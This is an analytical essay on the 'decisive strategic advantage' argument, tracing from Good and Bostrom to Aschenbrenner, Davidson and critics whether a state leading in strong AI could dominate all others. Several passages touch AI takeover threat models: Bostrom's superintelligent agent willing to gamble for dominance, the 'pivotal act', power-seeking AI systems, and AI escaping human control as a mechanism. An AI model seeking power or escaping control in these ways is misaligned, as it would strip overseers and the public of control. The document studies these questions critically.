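# Would the first state to build strong AI dominate all others? The decisive strategic advantage argument and its critics

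## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and where does the idea come from?

The decisive strategic advantage argument holds that the first state to build strong enough artificial intelligence could use it to dominate every other state. On this view, the winner gets nearly all the benefit and the others lose their power to resist. Researchers developed the idea over several decades, mostly with a single research project or machine in mind, and it became prominent in American debate about China only around 2024.

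A country that is late to adopt jet engines or semiconductors loses money and influence for some years, but it can usually catch up. If the decisive strategic advantage argument is right, a country that is late to strong AI may never get that chance, which gives governments a reason to put speed ahead of nearly everything else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that a government that accepts the argument would prioritize avoiding rules or voluntary limits that slow its own leading developers and trying to slow its rival's.

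### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Umbrella term for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | A system that could do the work of a national research agency, whether it matched the staff or far outdid them |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans | One system that drafts contracts, debugs flight software and plans drug trials as well as the specialists do |
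| Superintelligence | AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | A system that finishes in a week the theoretical work that would take a good laboratory decades |
| Intelligence explosion | A feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems | One system designs its successor in a year, and the successor designs a better one in six months |
| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence | A fast takeoff might last weeks, a slow one decades |
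| Lead time | How long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States |
| Capability gap | How much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment | The leader's system solves eight in ten of a set of engineering problems, the follower's five |

Writers define these terms differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition of AGI than the one in the table. They require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. They add that the label matters little to the argument, because any AI powerful enough to confer dominance would be a plausible target for a race, and such an AI might be narrower than AGI or well beyond it.

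The same lead time can produce very different capability gaps, depending on how fast AI improves. Suppose two states' systems improve along the same path, six months apart. The leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Much of the dispute about decisive advantage is therefore about the speed of takeoff.

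### From Good's machine to Bostrom's frontrunner

The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate that machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, and guessed it would come in 1978.

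Good supposed that if the first two such machines were in America and Russia, they would confer by satellite and decide to join into one, which he saw as a possible route to world government. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. His tone is half joking, and he gave no real reason why the machines would agree. Still, rivalry between states was part of the idea from early on, though neither state wins in Good's version.

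Good's better-known essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to its copyright year of 1965), followed a few years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under their control.

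The argument shows that a loop could start. It does not show how fast the loop would run, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put this into a schematic equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (the effective design effort that goes into improving it) and R is "recalcitrance" (how strongly it resists improvement). Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If each gain makes the next one harder, so that R also rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows only linearly. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he conceded that nobody understood well how recalcitrance behaves near the human level.

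*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a post by the blogger pimpale, traces how the idea developed between Good and Bostrom. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the intelligence explosion in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, argued that a takeoff might take days or even hours. He also coined "pivotal act" for the unilateral use of a well-behaved AI to halt all competing projects. This is close to the later notion of decisive advantage, except that the motive is safety.

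### Bostrom's definition and the singleton

Half of the book's theory had already appeared in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which used the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. All of these could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

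He wrote that one way a singleton could form is through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology that gives one agency a decisive lead, which it then uses to stop others from catching up. In the same note, he also treats this route as a danger. One of the outcomes he lists that an earlier singleton could prevent is a single state gaining superintelligence and using it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources.

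Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* named this kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage". A project has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination can require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any attack that others could mount. By that standard, a state that could destroy all its rivals but would be destroyed in return would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

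Bostrom argued that whether a frontrunner reaches that bar depends largely on takeoff speed. In a takeoff of hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. In one lasting many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate the others. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. Authors label these speeds differently. For example, pimpale calls a takeoff of months to years "slow" and expects nothing faster from today's language models, while Bostrom's example of a medium takeoff lasts one year.

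Early readers saw how much the argument depended on speed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the chapter in an online reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, above all if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. The discussion had started from a team with a billion-dollar budget, and Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in its productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. A superpower starts from a far larger base and would need a much smaller multiple, which is one reason the argument is easier to make for states than for the small projects often considered in early discussions.

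### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from choosing to use it. His historical example was the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not use that monopoly to create a singleton. It did not threaten a first strike to do so, and it failed to negotiate a world authority over nuclear technology. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine digest of the chapter, summarizes his reasons for thinking that an artificial agent might behave differently.

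Human organisations rarely gamble everything. In Bostrom's example, a state will not usually risk its whole territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. People who plan to seize power must also worry that a smaller faction among them will then seize it from the rest. And conquest by nuclear war would have had almost unthinkable moral, political and human consequences. A superintelligent machine might be willing to take large gambles and have no internal factions, so the first two restraints might not apply to it.

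These two points concern a machine that acts for itself. A government that owned such a machine would still be a human organisation, with the same caution and factions. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged, or could persuade foreign populations to disarm voluntarily. Because it would do so little harm, a first strike of that kind would be far more tempting to a government than one with the bombs of the 1940s, but it would also require a much greater superiority than the bomb ever gave.

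The post by pimpale adds willingness to the definition. Under this definition, an actor has a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. A germ weapon that killed nearly everyone might then count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition is better for forecasting what a leading state would do. But rivals cannot see a government's will directly and tend to plan against what it can do, so Bostrom's definition better captures the fear that would drive a race.

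### Three claims of different strength

Public debate often conflates the claims that strong AI would be very useful, that the first state to have it would lead the others, and that this lead would let the state dominate all of them. Only the third concerns decisive strategic advantage. Electricity was very useful but did not let any state dominate the rest, and Britain could not dictate to every other great power even when it led the world in steam power.

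Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a state can lead others without dominating them. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in its political aims each time. These wars suggest that a state able to destroy an opponent can still be unable to control it without greater sacrifices than it will accept. Mateusz also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age tools but have driven off many of the outsiders who tried to make contact. This example is weaker, because outsiders have had little to gain there and have not tried very hard.

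Those who favour racing also use terms that blur this distinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems hasty, at least for Amodei's phrase, since a country can have robust military superiority over a rival that keeps its government, army and nuclear weapons.

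### The premises behind the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a chain of four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some other very powerful AI, soon.
2. Whoever controls such AI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on which actor gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

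Feasibility is a factual premise. The engineering will work within a given time or it will not, although money can shift the date.

Whether AI would give one state dominance depends partly on the facts about what it could do for factories, laboratories and weapons, and partly on strategy, since other states can copy, hide, retaliate or strike early. Mateusz usefully distinguishes the claim that an AI able to confer dominance is possible in principle from the claim that the United States could build one soon enough, in present conditions, to justify the investment. A person can accept the first claim and still doubt that any existing government could build such an AI in time.

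The premise that it matters who wins is strategic, but it also contains a value judgement. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would make its domination permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the premise does not depend on this fear, because any hostile state with such an advantage would be a grave threat. They also distinguish national self-interest from morality. To show that a country morally ought to race, one would have to argue that its victory would be much better for the world, which is harder to establish than that it would be better for the country.

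The premise that other states are racing concerns their intentions, which respond to what their rivals do. Mateusz notes that the Manhattan Project and the bombings of 1945 spurred the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal, and warns that an American crash programme for AI could prompt the Chinese programme it was meant to counter.

Of the four premises, the one about dominance does the most to make the contest a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that without it, progress in AI would still bring large benefits, but there would be no finishing line, just as there is no "GDP race". Losing would also be much less frightening, because the other nations could together hold out against the leader and might catch up. As they summarise the reasoning for the premise, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and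 technological progress and improve a society's decisions. The resulting massive economic and technological superiority would then turn into military superiority.

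## How would a lead in AI turn into power over other states?

A better AI system does not by itself give one government power over another. Writers who expect a decisive strategic advantage usually have a chain of events in mind. First, AI automates AI research, so the leader's systems improve faster. The leader then runs many copies of them to do science and engineering, and robots and factories multiply. This gives the leader new weapons and a huge volume of equipment, and other states give in or lose a war.

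Every link has to hold, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any one link. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance. Some proposed chains are shorter because they rely on economic weight, hacking or persuasion instead of war.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known account of how a lead in AI would become power over other states is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human scientists, inventing day and night. If they worked on weapons, a state could make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this to fitting the military history of the twentieth century into less than ten years, with armies going from horses and rifles to tanks within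 a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

Aschenbrenner's evidence that a lead in AI would decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers normally want three to five times the manpower of entrenched defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner gives its losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and stresses that it consisted of ordinary advances in guided munitions, early stealth, sensors, tank sights and aircraft. He argues that a decisive advantage therefore requires nothing "godlike", and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence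 could be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

The 1991 Gulf War shows that an army with equipment decades ahead of its opponent's can rout a large force, if its troops are already trained to use it. The dispute is over whether a lead of one to three years in AI would produce a lead of decades in equipment, and the war is not evidence of that. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition drove its army out of Kuwait but left its government in power.

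Aschenbrenner argues that the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. Once robots can do physical work, he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and the leader's factories could produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He expects this advantage to be large enough to disarm even a nuclear power. If the intelligence explosion is very fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, because the first superintelligences could act before any new factories were built. They could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms or design new pathogens. He would prefer a bargain in which the United States, once it is clearly going to win, offers China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation.

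When Aschenbrenner wrote, he thought AGI might arrive around 2027, and the early part of his forecast has held up best so far. Damon Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, though he thinks current systems are not close to AGI. Days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the American government put temporary export controls on it because of its hacking abilities. The industrial and military parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast remain untested.

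Later events have weakened one of Aschenbrenner's examples. To show what better technology can do, he cited Israel and its allies, who stopped about 99 percent of some 300 Iranian missiles in 2024. By September 2026, a war with Iran had heavily depleted American munitions, including high-end interceptors, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Even good interceptors run out if the enemy has enough missiles, so a state that led in AI would also need to outproduce its rivals.

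### Automating AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the leader can expand its research staff by copying the AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* predicts that soon after full automation it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones. The automated researchers could improve the software that runs on existing chips, so progress would not have to wait for new chip factories. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60 percent or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.

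Even full automation might not produce runaway improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what else it would take. They use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent. Better algorithms change the pace of further improvement directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder. They also change it indirectly, by making AI systems more capable and so more useful in research. With no extra people or chips, progress accelerates only if

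ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the pace at which they improve, and C is the capability of the AI systems. The first term is the direct effect and the product is the indirect one. Suppose making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises their pace of improvement by 0.3 percent directly and raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 percent. The sum is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Better algorithms then still speed up further improvement, but their growth rate falls over time unless somebody adds researchers or computing power.

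Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. For acceleration to sustain itself, one more point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising. On this evidence, the feedback loop exists but is too weak to sustain acceleration, though they warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

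Automating AI research could speed up progress only slightly if computing power for experiments, data, or human judgement about which ideas to pursue is scarce. The balance between states depends on which of these is the main limit. If it is computing power, the state with the most chips gains the most from automation, and a follower that steals the leader's algorithms will still be short of chips.

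### Copies that do science and engineering

The argument also requires that systems good at AI research be good at physics, materials and weapons design, which they might not be. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing AI systems against research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most valuable work needs. A state's AI systems could gain narrow capabilities explosively fast yet be of little use outside its data centres.

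If the skills do carry over, organisations that want a breakthrough may no longer need the best people in a field or a way to coordinate many kinds of expert. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), AI can be worth using even when its chance of success per attempt is a tiny fraction of a good human team's, because each attempt costs so little. Suppose a human team spends $1 million per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, so that each success costs $10 million on average. An AI system that spends $100 per attempt and succeeds once in 10,000 tries would average $1 million per success. Strategic advantage would then depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power and energy.

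This arithmetic works only where failures are easy to recognise. A computer can check a program or a formal proof in seconds, but someone has to build and fire a new torpedo to find out whether it works. pimpale lists physical experiments, power and other slow or costly inputs among the reasons intelligence alone may not produce a wonder weapon.

### Robots and factories

Binder makes the most detailed case that AGI would multiply physical production. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control robots, and that robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

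To estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, he uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human labour with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In his model, physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, since extra factories are useless without extra workers. An automated economy could build the workers too, so it could reinvest more. Even if it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

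By this reckoning, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the follower's production if both states start with industrial bases of equal size. If the follower's base is twice as large at the start, the leader ends up with only twice the follower's production. Binder also expects growth to be slower at first, with total production taking several years to double and electricity generation about four. In that period, a two-year head start would multiply the leader's electricity generation by about 1.4.

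Tasks that machines cannot do could also slow growth. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, calculates that growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13 percent of tasks, but its model leaves out such bottlenecks. With them, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and growth would trail off. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. He also thinks regulation could delay the build-out but not stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer.

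The first state to build strong AI might not lead in building robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. If that happened, building AGI first would not be enough for a state to dominate the others.

### New weapons, and getting others to give in

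The side with the most advanced weapons does not always win. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), advantage in modern war goes increasingly to whoever can sustain a favorable exchange ratio, making the enemy lose much more in each encounter. A defender who fires a $2 million interceptor at every $20,000 drone spends a hundred times as much as the attacker. A state that trails in AI, but whose AI is good enough for cheap drones, could therefore wear down a leader that relies on aircraft carriers and advanced fighters. Robot factories could reverse that ratio by making interceptors cheap, which is another reason the industrial part of the chain is so important.

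A state with superior forces still has to make others submit. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which keep working after a state reveals them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralize if they knew about them. Nuclear weapons are public, so threatening to use them can be enough, whereas a state with a hidden drone swarm has to use it to benefit from it. A leading state that hopes to win without fighting therefore needs a capability it can safely reveal, and revealing it gives rivals time to look for a countermeasure.

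Believers in dominance mostly expect the final step to come from new weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks that disable retaliation, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Neither yet exists in the form they would need. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes a race for such an advantage, treat how an AI lead would become a decisive advantage as an open research question. They ask which weapons would be decisive, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether other countries could retaliate. They also ask whether a leader could succeed peacefully, by demonstrating its capabilities and giving credible guarantees of shared benefits and non-aggression. Aschenbrenner's bargain with China would depend on similar guarantees, but he does not explain what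 would make China believe them.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without threatening anyone. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks that after AGI the growth rate itself could keep rising, since a country could turn its output into more AI and robot labour and use that labour to produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. His illustration uses the equation

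Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose two self-contained blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001, so that they begin by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years they produce 150 and 67, and after fifteen years 600 and 100. The larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent, and it passes 99 percent in the seventeenth year. The equation runs to infinity soon afterwards, so it can only describe a limited period.

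Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. An eightfold rise from a quarter would exceed 100 percent, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

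No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductors in particular depend on firms in many countries. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, though, and might accept a few bad months if output were doubling every year. He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would worry about being outgrown next. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within one country the government could prevent a split.

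Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. American companies would also earn most by selling AI labour to places that already have workers and factories, so a German factory might build the new robots. To prevent this diffusion, the US government would have to ban some very profitable sales by American companies, stop spies and hackers, and keep rivals from taking exported machines apart. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort of this kind, most plausibly by an American-led bloc against authoritarian states.

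A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted there, disputes how much diffusion would help followers. The commenter argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed and would not become 100 times faster just because the leader's progress did. That is a good point about a follower without strong AI, but a follower only slightly behind could use its own AI to copy the leader.

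Davidson also discusses unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the solar system's resources, making a temporary lead permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar warning about countries at the technological frontier. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources. RAND, an American research organisation, has since developed the related idea of a "decisive economic advantage", in which feedback loops reinforce an early lead.

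Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. This is a large omission, because states that saw their share of the world economy shrinking towards 1 percent might have years to act, and several of them have nuclear weapons.

### Cyber operations and persuasion

Hacking would let the leading state attack without first manufacturing weapons. As pimpale notes, a cyberweapon requires only a computer, while a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. But to win a war outright, a cyberattack would have to disable most of the enemy's important forces at about the same time and keep them disabled until the attacker had secured control. The enemy could disconnect networks, switch to manual procedures and repair the damage. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 show that a government already regards hacking skill as a matter of national security, but they are not evidence that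 AI can disable a major power's armed forces.

Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility that a state could gain a decisive advantage through disinformation, propaganda and manipulation, without physical attacks, hacking or economic superiority. They do not estimate how likely this is. The leading state would have to change what rival governments do, and persuading their citizens might not be enough, especially in an autocracy. A government that noticed the manipulation could also restrict foreign media and AI services. Superhuman persuasion could still weaken alliances or win over officials, which would make other routes to dominance easier.

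### Turning capability into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms:

1. faster economic growth and higher industrial output
2. a tighter hold on the information that reaches people around the world
3. weapons and other military tools that did not exist before
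4. AI systems that pursue the wrong goals on a large scale or escape human control
5. knock-on effects in politics

These mechanisms can also reduce a state's power. The first state to build AGI might end up weaker than a state that was behind it if its government lost control of the AGI or if the AGI's effects caused its society to break down.

Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to be more cost-effective than other ways of doing them. He thinks turning AGI into dominance could sometimes prove unworkable. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly warns that the countries with the best AI models will not necessarily benefit most economically. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models could become military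 domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

The same objection is especially strong for weapons. Engineers have to test a new missile, officials have to fund it, factories have to tool up, crews have to learn to use it, and commanders then have to change their plans to take advantage of it. pimpale adds that a novel weapon may be hard to integrate into existing forces and may fail when soldiers first use it in the field. If design and paperwork take five years of a ten-year programme, and testing, production and training take the other five, an AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would only halve the total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and consider it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

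Those who expect a decisive advantage can reply that strong AI would speed up the slow steps too. It could simulate thousands of designs, draft contracts, run assembly lines and pilot uncrewed weapons. Binder expects AGI to spread through an economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains.

This reply is strong for design, planning and administration, which consist mostly of thinking. It is weaker for testing, because a simulation of a new kind of weapon needs real measurements to be reliable. It is also weaker for production until the robot factories exist, and by Binder's own figures, building them takes years.

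States partly choose how to organise their militaries. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, lists a state's ability to understand and adapt to change among the main things AI could strengthen or threaten. Governments may also choose to keep steps that slow military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American and Chinese presidents reached an unwritten understanding in late 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

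These delays can differ between rivals. If a state built strong AI two years before its rival but took three years longer to turn designs into trained and equipped forces, it would have those forces a year after its rival did.

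## How far ahead in machine intelligence would a state have to be?

No fixed number of months would guarantee a decisive advantage, because the same lead time produces a much larger capability gap when AI is improving quickly.

### A worked example

If the capability of AI software doubles every 6 months, a leader 4 months ahead has software about 1.6 times (2^(4/6)) as capable as the follower's.

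Now suppose that the leader automates AI research and its progress becomes 4 times faster, so its capability doubles every month and a half. The follower does the same 4 months later. During those 4 months, the leader's capability doubles almost three times, while the follower still improves at the old pace. When the follower reaches the faster pace, the leader is 2^(4/1.5), or about 6.3, times as capable. With a 24-month lead, it would be 2^(24/1.5), or about 65,000, times as capable.

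| Lead time | Gap before either state automates AI research | Gap once both have done so |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | about 65,000 times |

From then on both states improve equally fast, so the gap stays constant unless progress speeds up again. If progress became another 4 times faster, and the leader again reached the faster pace 4 months earlier, the gap would grow from 6.3 times to about 1,600 times.

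These figures are only illustrative. IFP, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that less is known about how much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a 4-month lead would produce a software advantage of about 100 times, and a 24-month lead an advantage of about a trillion times. It is hard to say what a trillionfold advantage would mean, and progress would probably reach some limit long before then.

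Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that the United States currently leads by "at least several months". It suggests that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures.

A state with ten times the software capability of its rival would not necessarily have ten times the military power. If military power rose by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in software capability, a 6.3-fold lead in software would make a state about 1.4 times as strong as an otherwise equal rival, and a 65,000-fold lead would make it about 9 times as strong. Nobody has measured the actual relationship, and it may not be smooth. Better software might add very little military power until it could do something new, such as disable a whole air-defence network,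 and then add a great deal at once.

Armed forces are also slow to absorb new technology, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* concludes that a lead of months means almost nothing militarily. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to field a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone swarms within weeks. That is plausible for an army that already has thousands of networked drones and only has to update their software.

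### Bostrom on the lag between projects

Bostrom compared the speed of takeoff with the usual time gap between rival projects. In his historical examples, according to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The Soviet Union, for example, put a satellite into orbit about four months before the United States. If the gaps between AI projects were similar, only a fast takeoff would reliably produce a single winner. *The Polarity Problem* applies the same comparison to power-seeking AI systems rather than states, and argues that a single winner is more likely if the first system gains power quickly relative to the time before the next appears.

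Bostrom also argued that the first project might win even if the second began its takeoff before the first had finished. When progress keeps accelerating, even a short lag can produce a huge gap. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader completes its tenth doubling, a thousandfold gain, just before the end of the twelfth month. By then, a follower one month behind has completed only three doublings, an eightfold gain.

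Spying on the leader might not help a rival catch up in time. Bostrom thought that even a project that closely monitored the leader might need months to switch to the leader's approach. One member of Grace's reading group asked why a government that had the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, or that the code might be written for different hardware. These reasons could explain a delay of weeks or months, which would be too long to catch up in a very fast takeoff but not in one that lasted years.

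The lags Bostrom cites between leaders and followers come largely from bombs and space programmes, in which a follower had to build its own plants and rockets. A follower in AI also needs data centres, but it can copy the software in hours. Grace adds that until an AI system produces most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world. Other projects would therefore also be improving quickly in that period.

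### Kokotajlo on slow takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner, even though many projects would advance together. He assumed that Christiano was right to expect a future like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

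He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. He measured this advantage using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

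If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the 30 years shrink to between 3 years and about 4 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took four years, a state that was 14 months ahead would have the equivalent of a 30-year lead. Thirty years is also the upper end of the estimate in *Situational Awareness* of the coalition's lead over Iraq.

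The historical claim is less certain than it sounds, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian. An ironclad could sink a wooden fleet, but conquering the world also takes fuel, spare parts and soldiers to hold the territory. The Germany of 1939 imported much of its oil, and if it had been placed in the world of 1910, it might not have found enough suitable fuel to keep its tanks moving.

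Critics had told him that to get so far ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published discoveries and its own secret ones. Suppose that in one year the world publishes 900 discoveries, the leader makes 60 in secret and the runner-up makes 40 in secret. The leader can use 960 and the runner-up 940. The leader has moved ahead, although it made only 6 percent of the year's discoveries.

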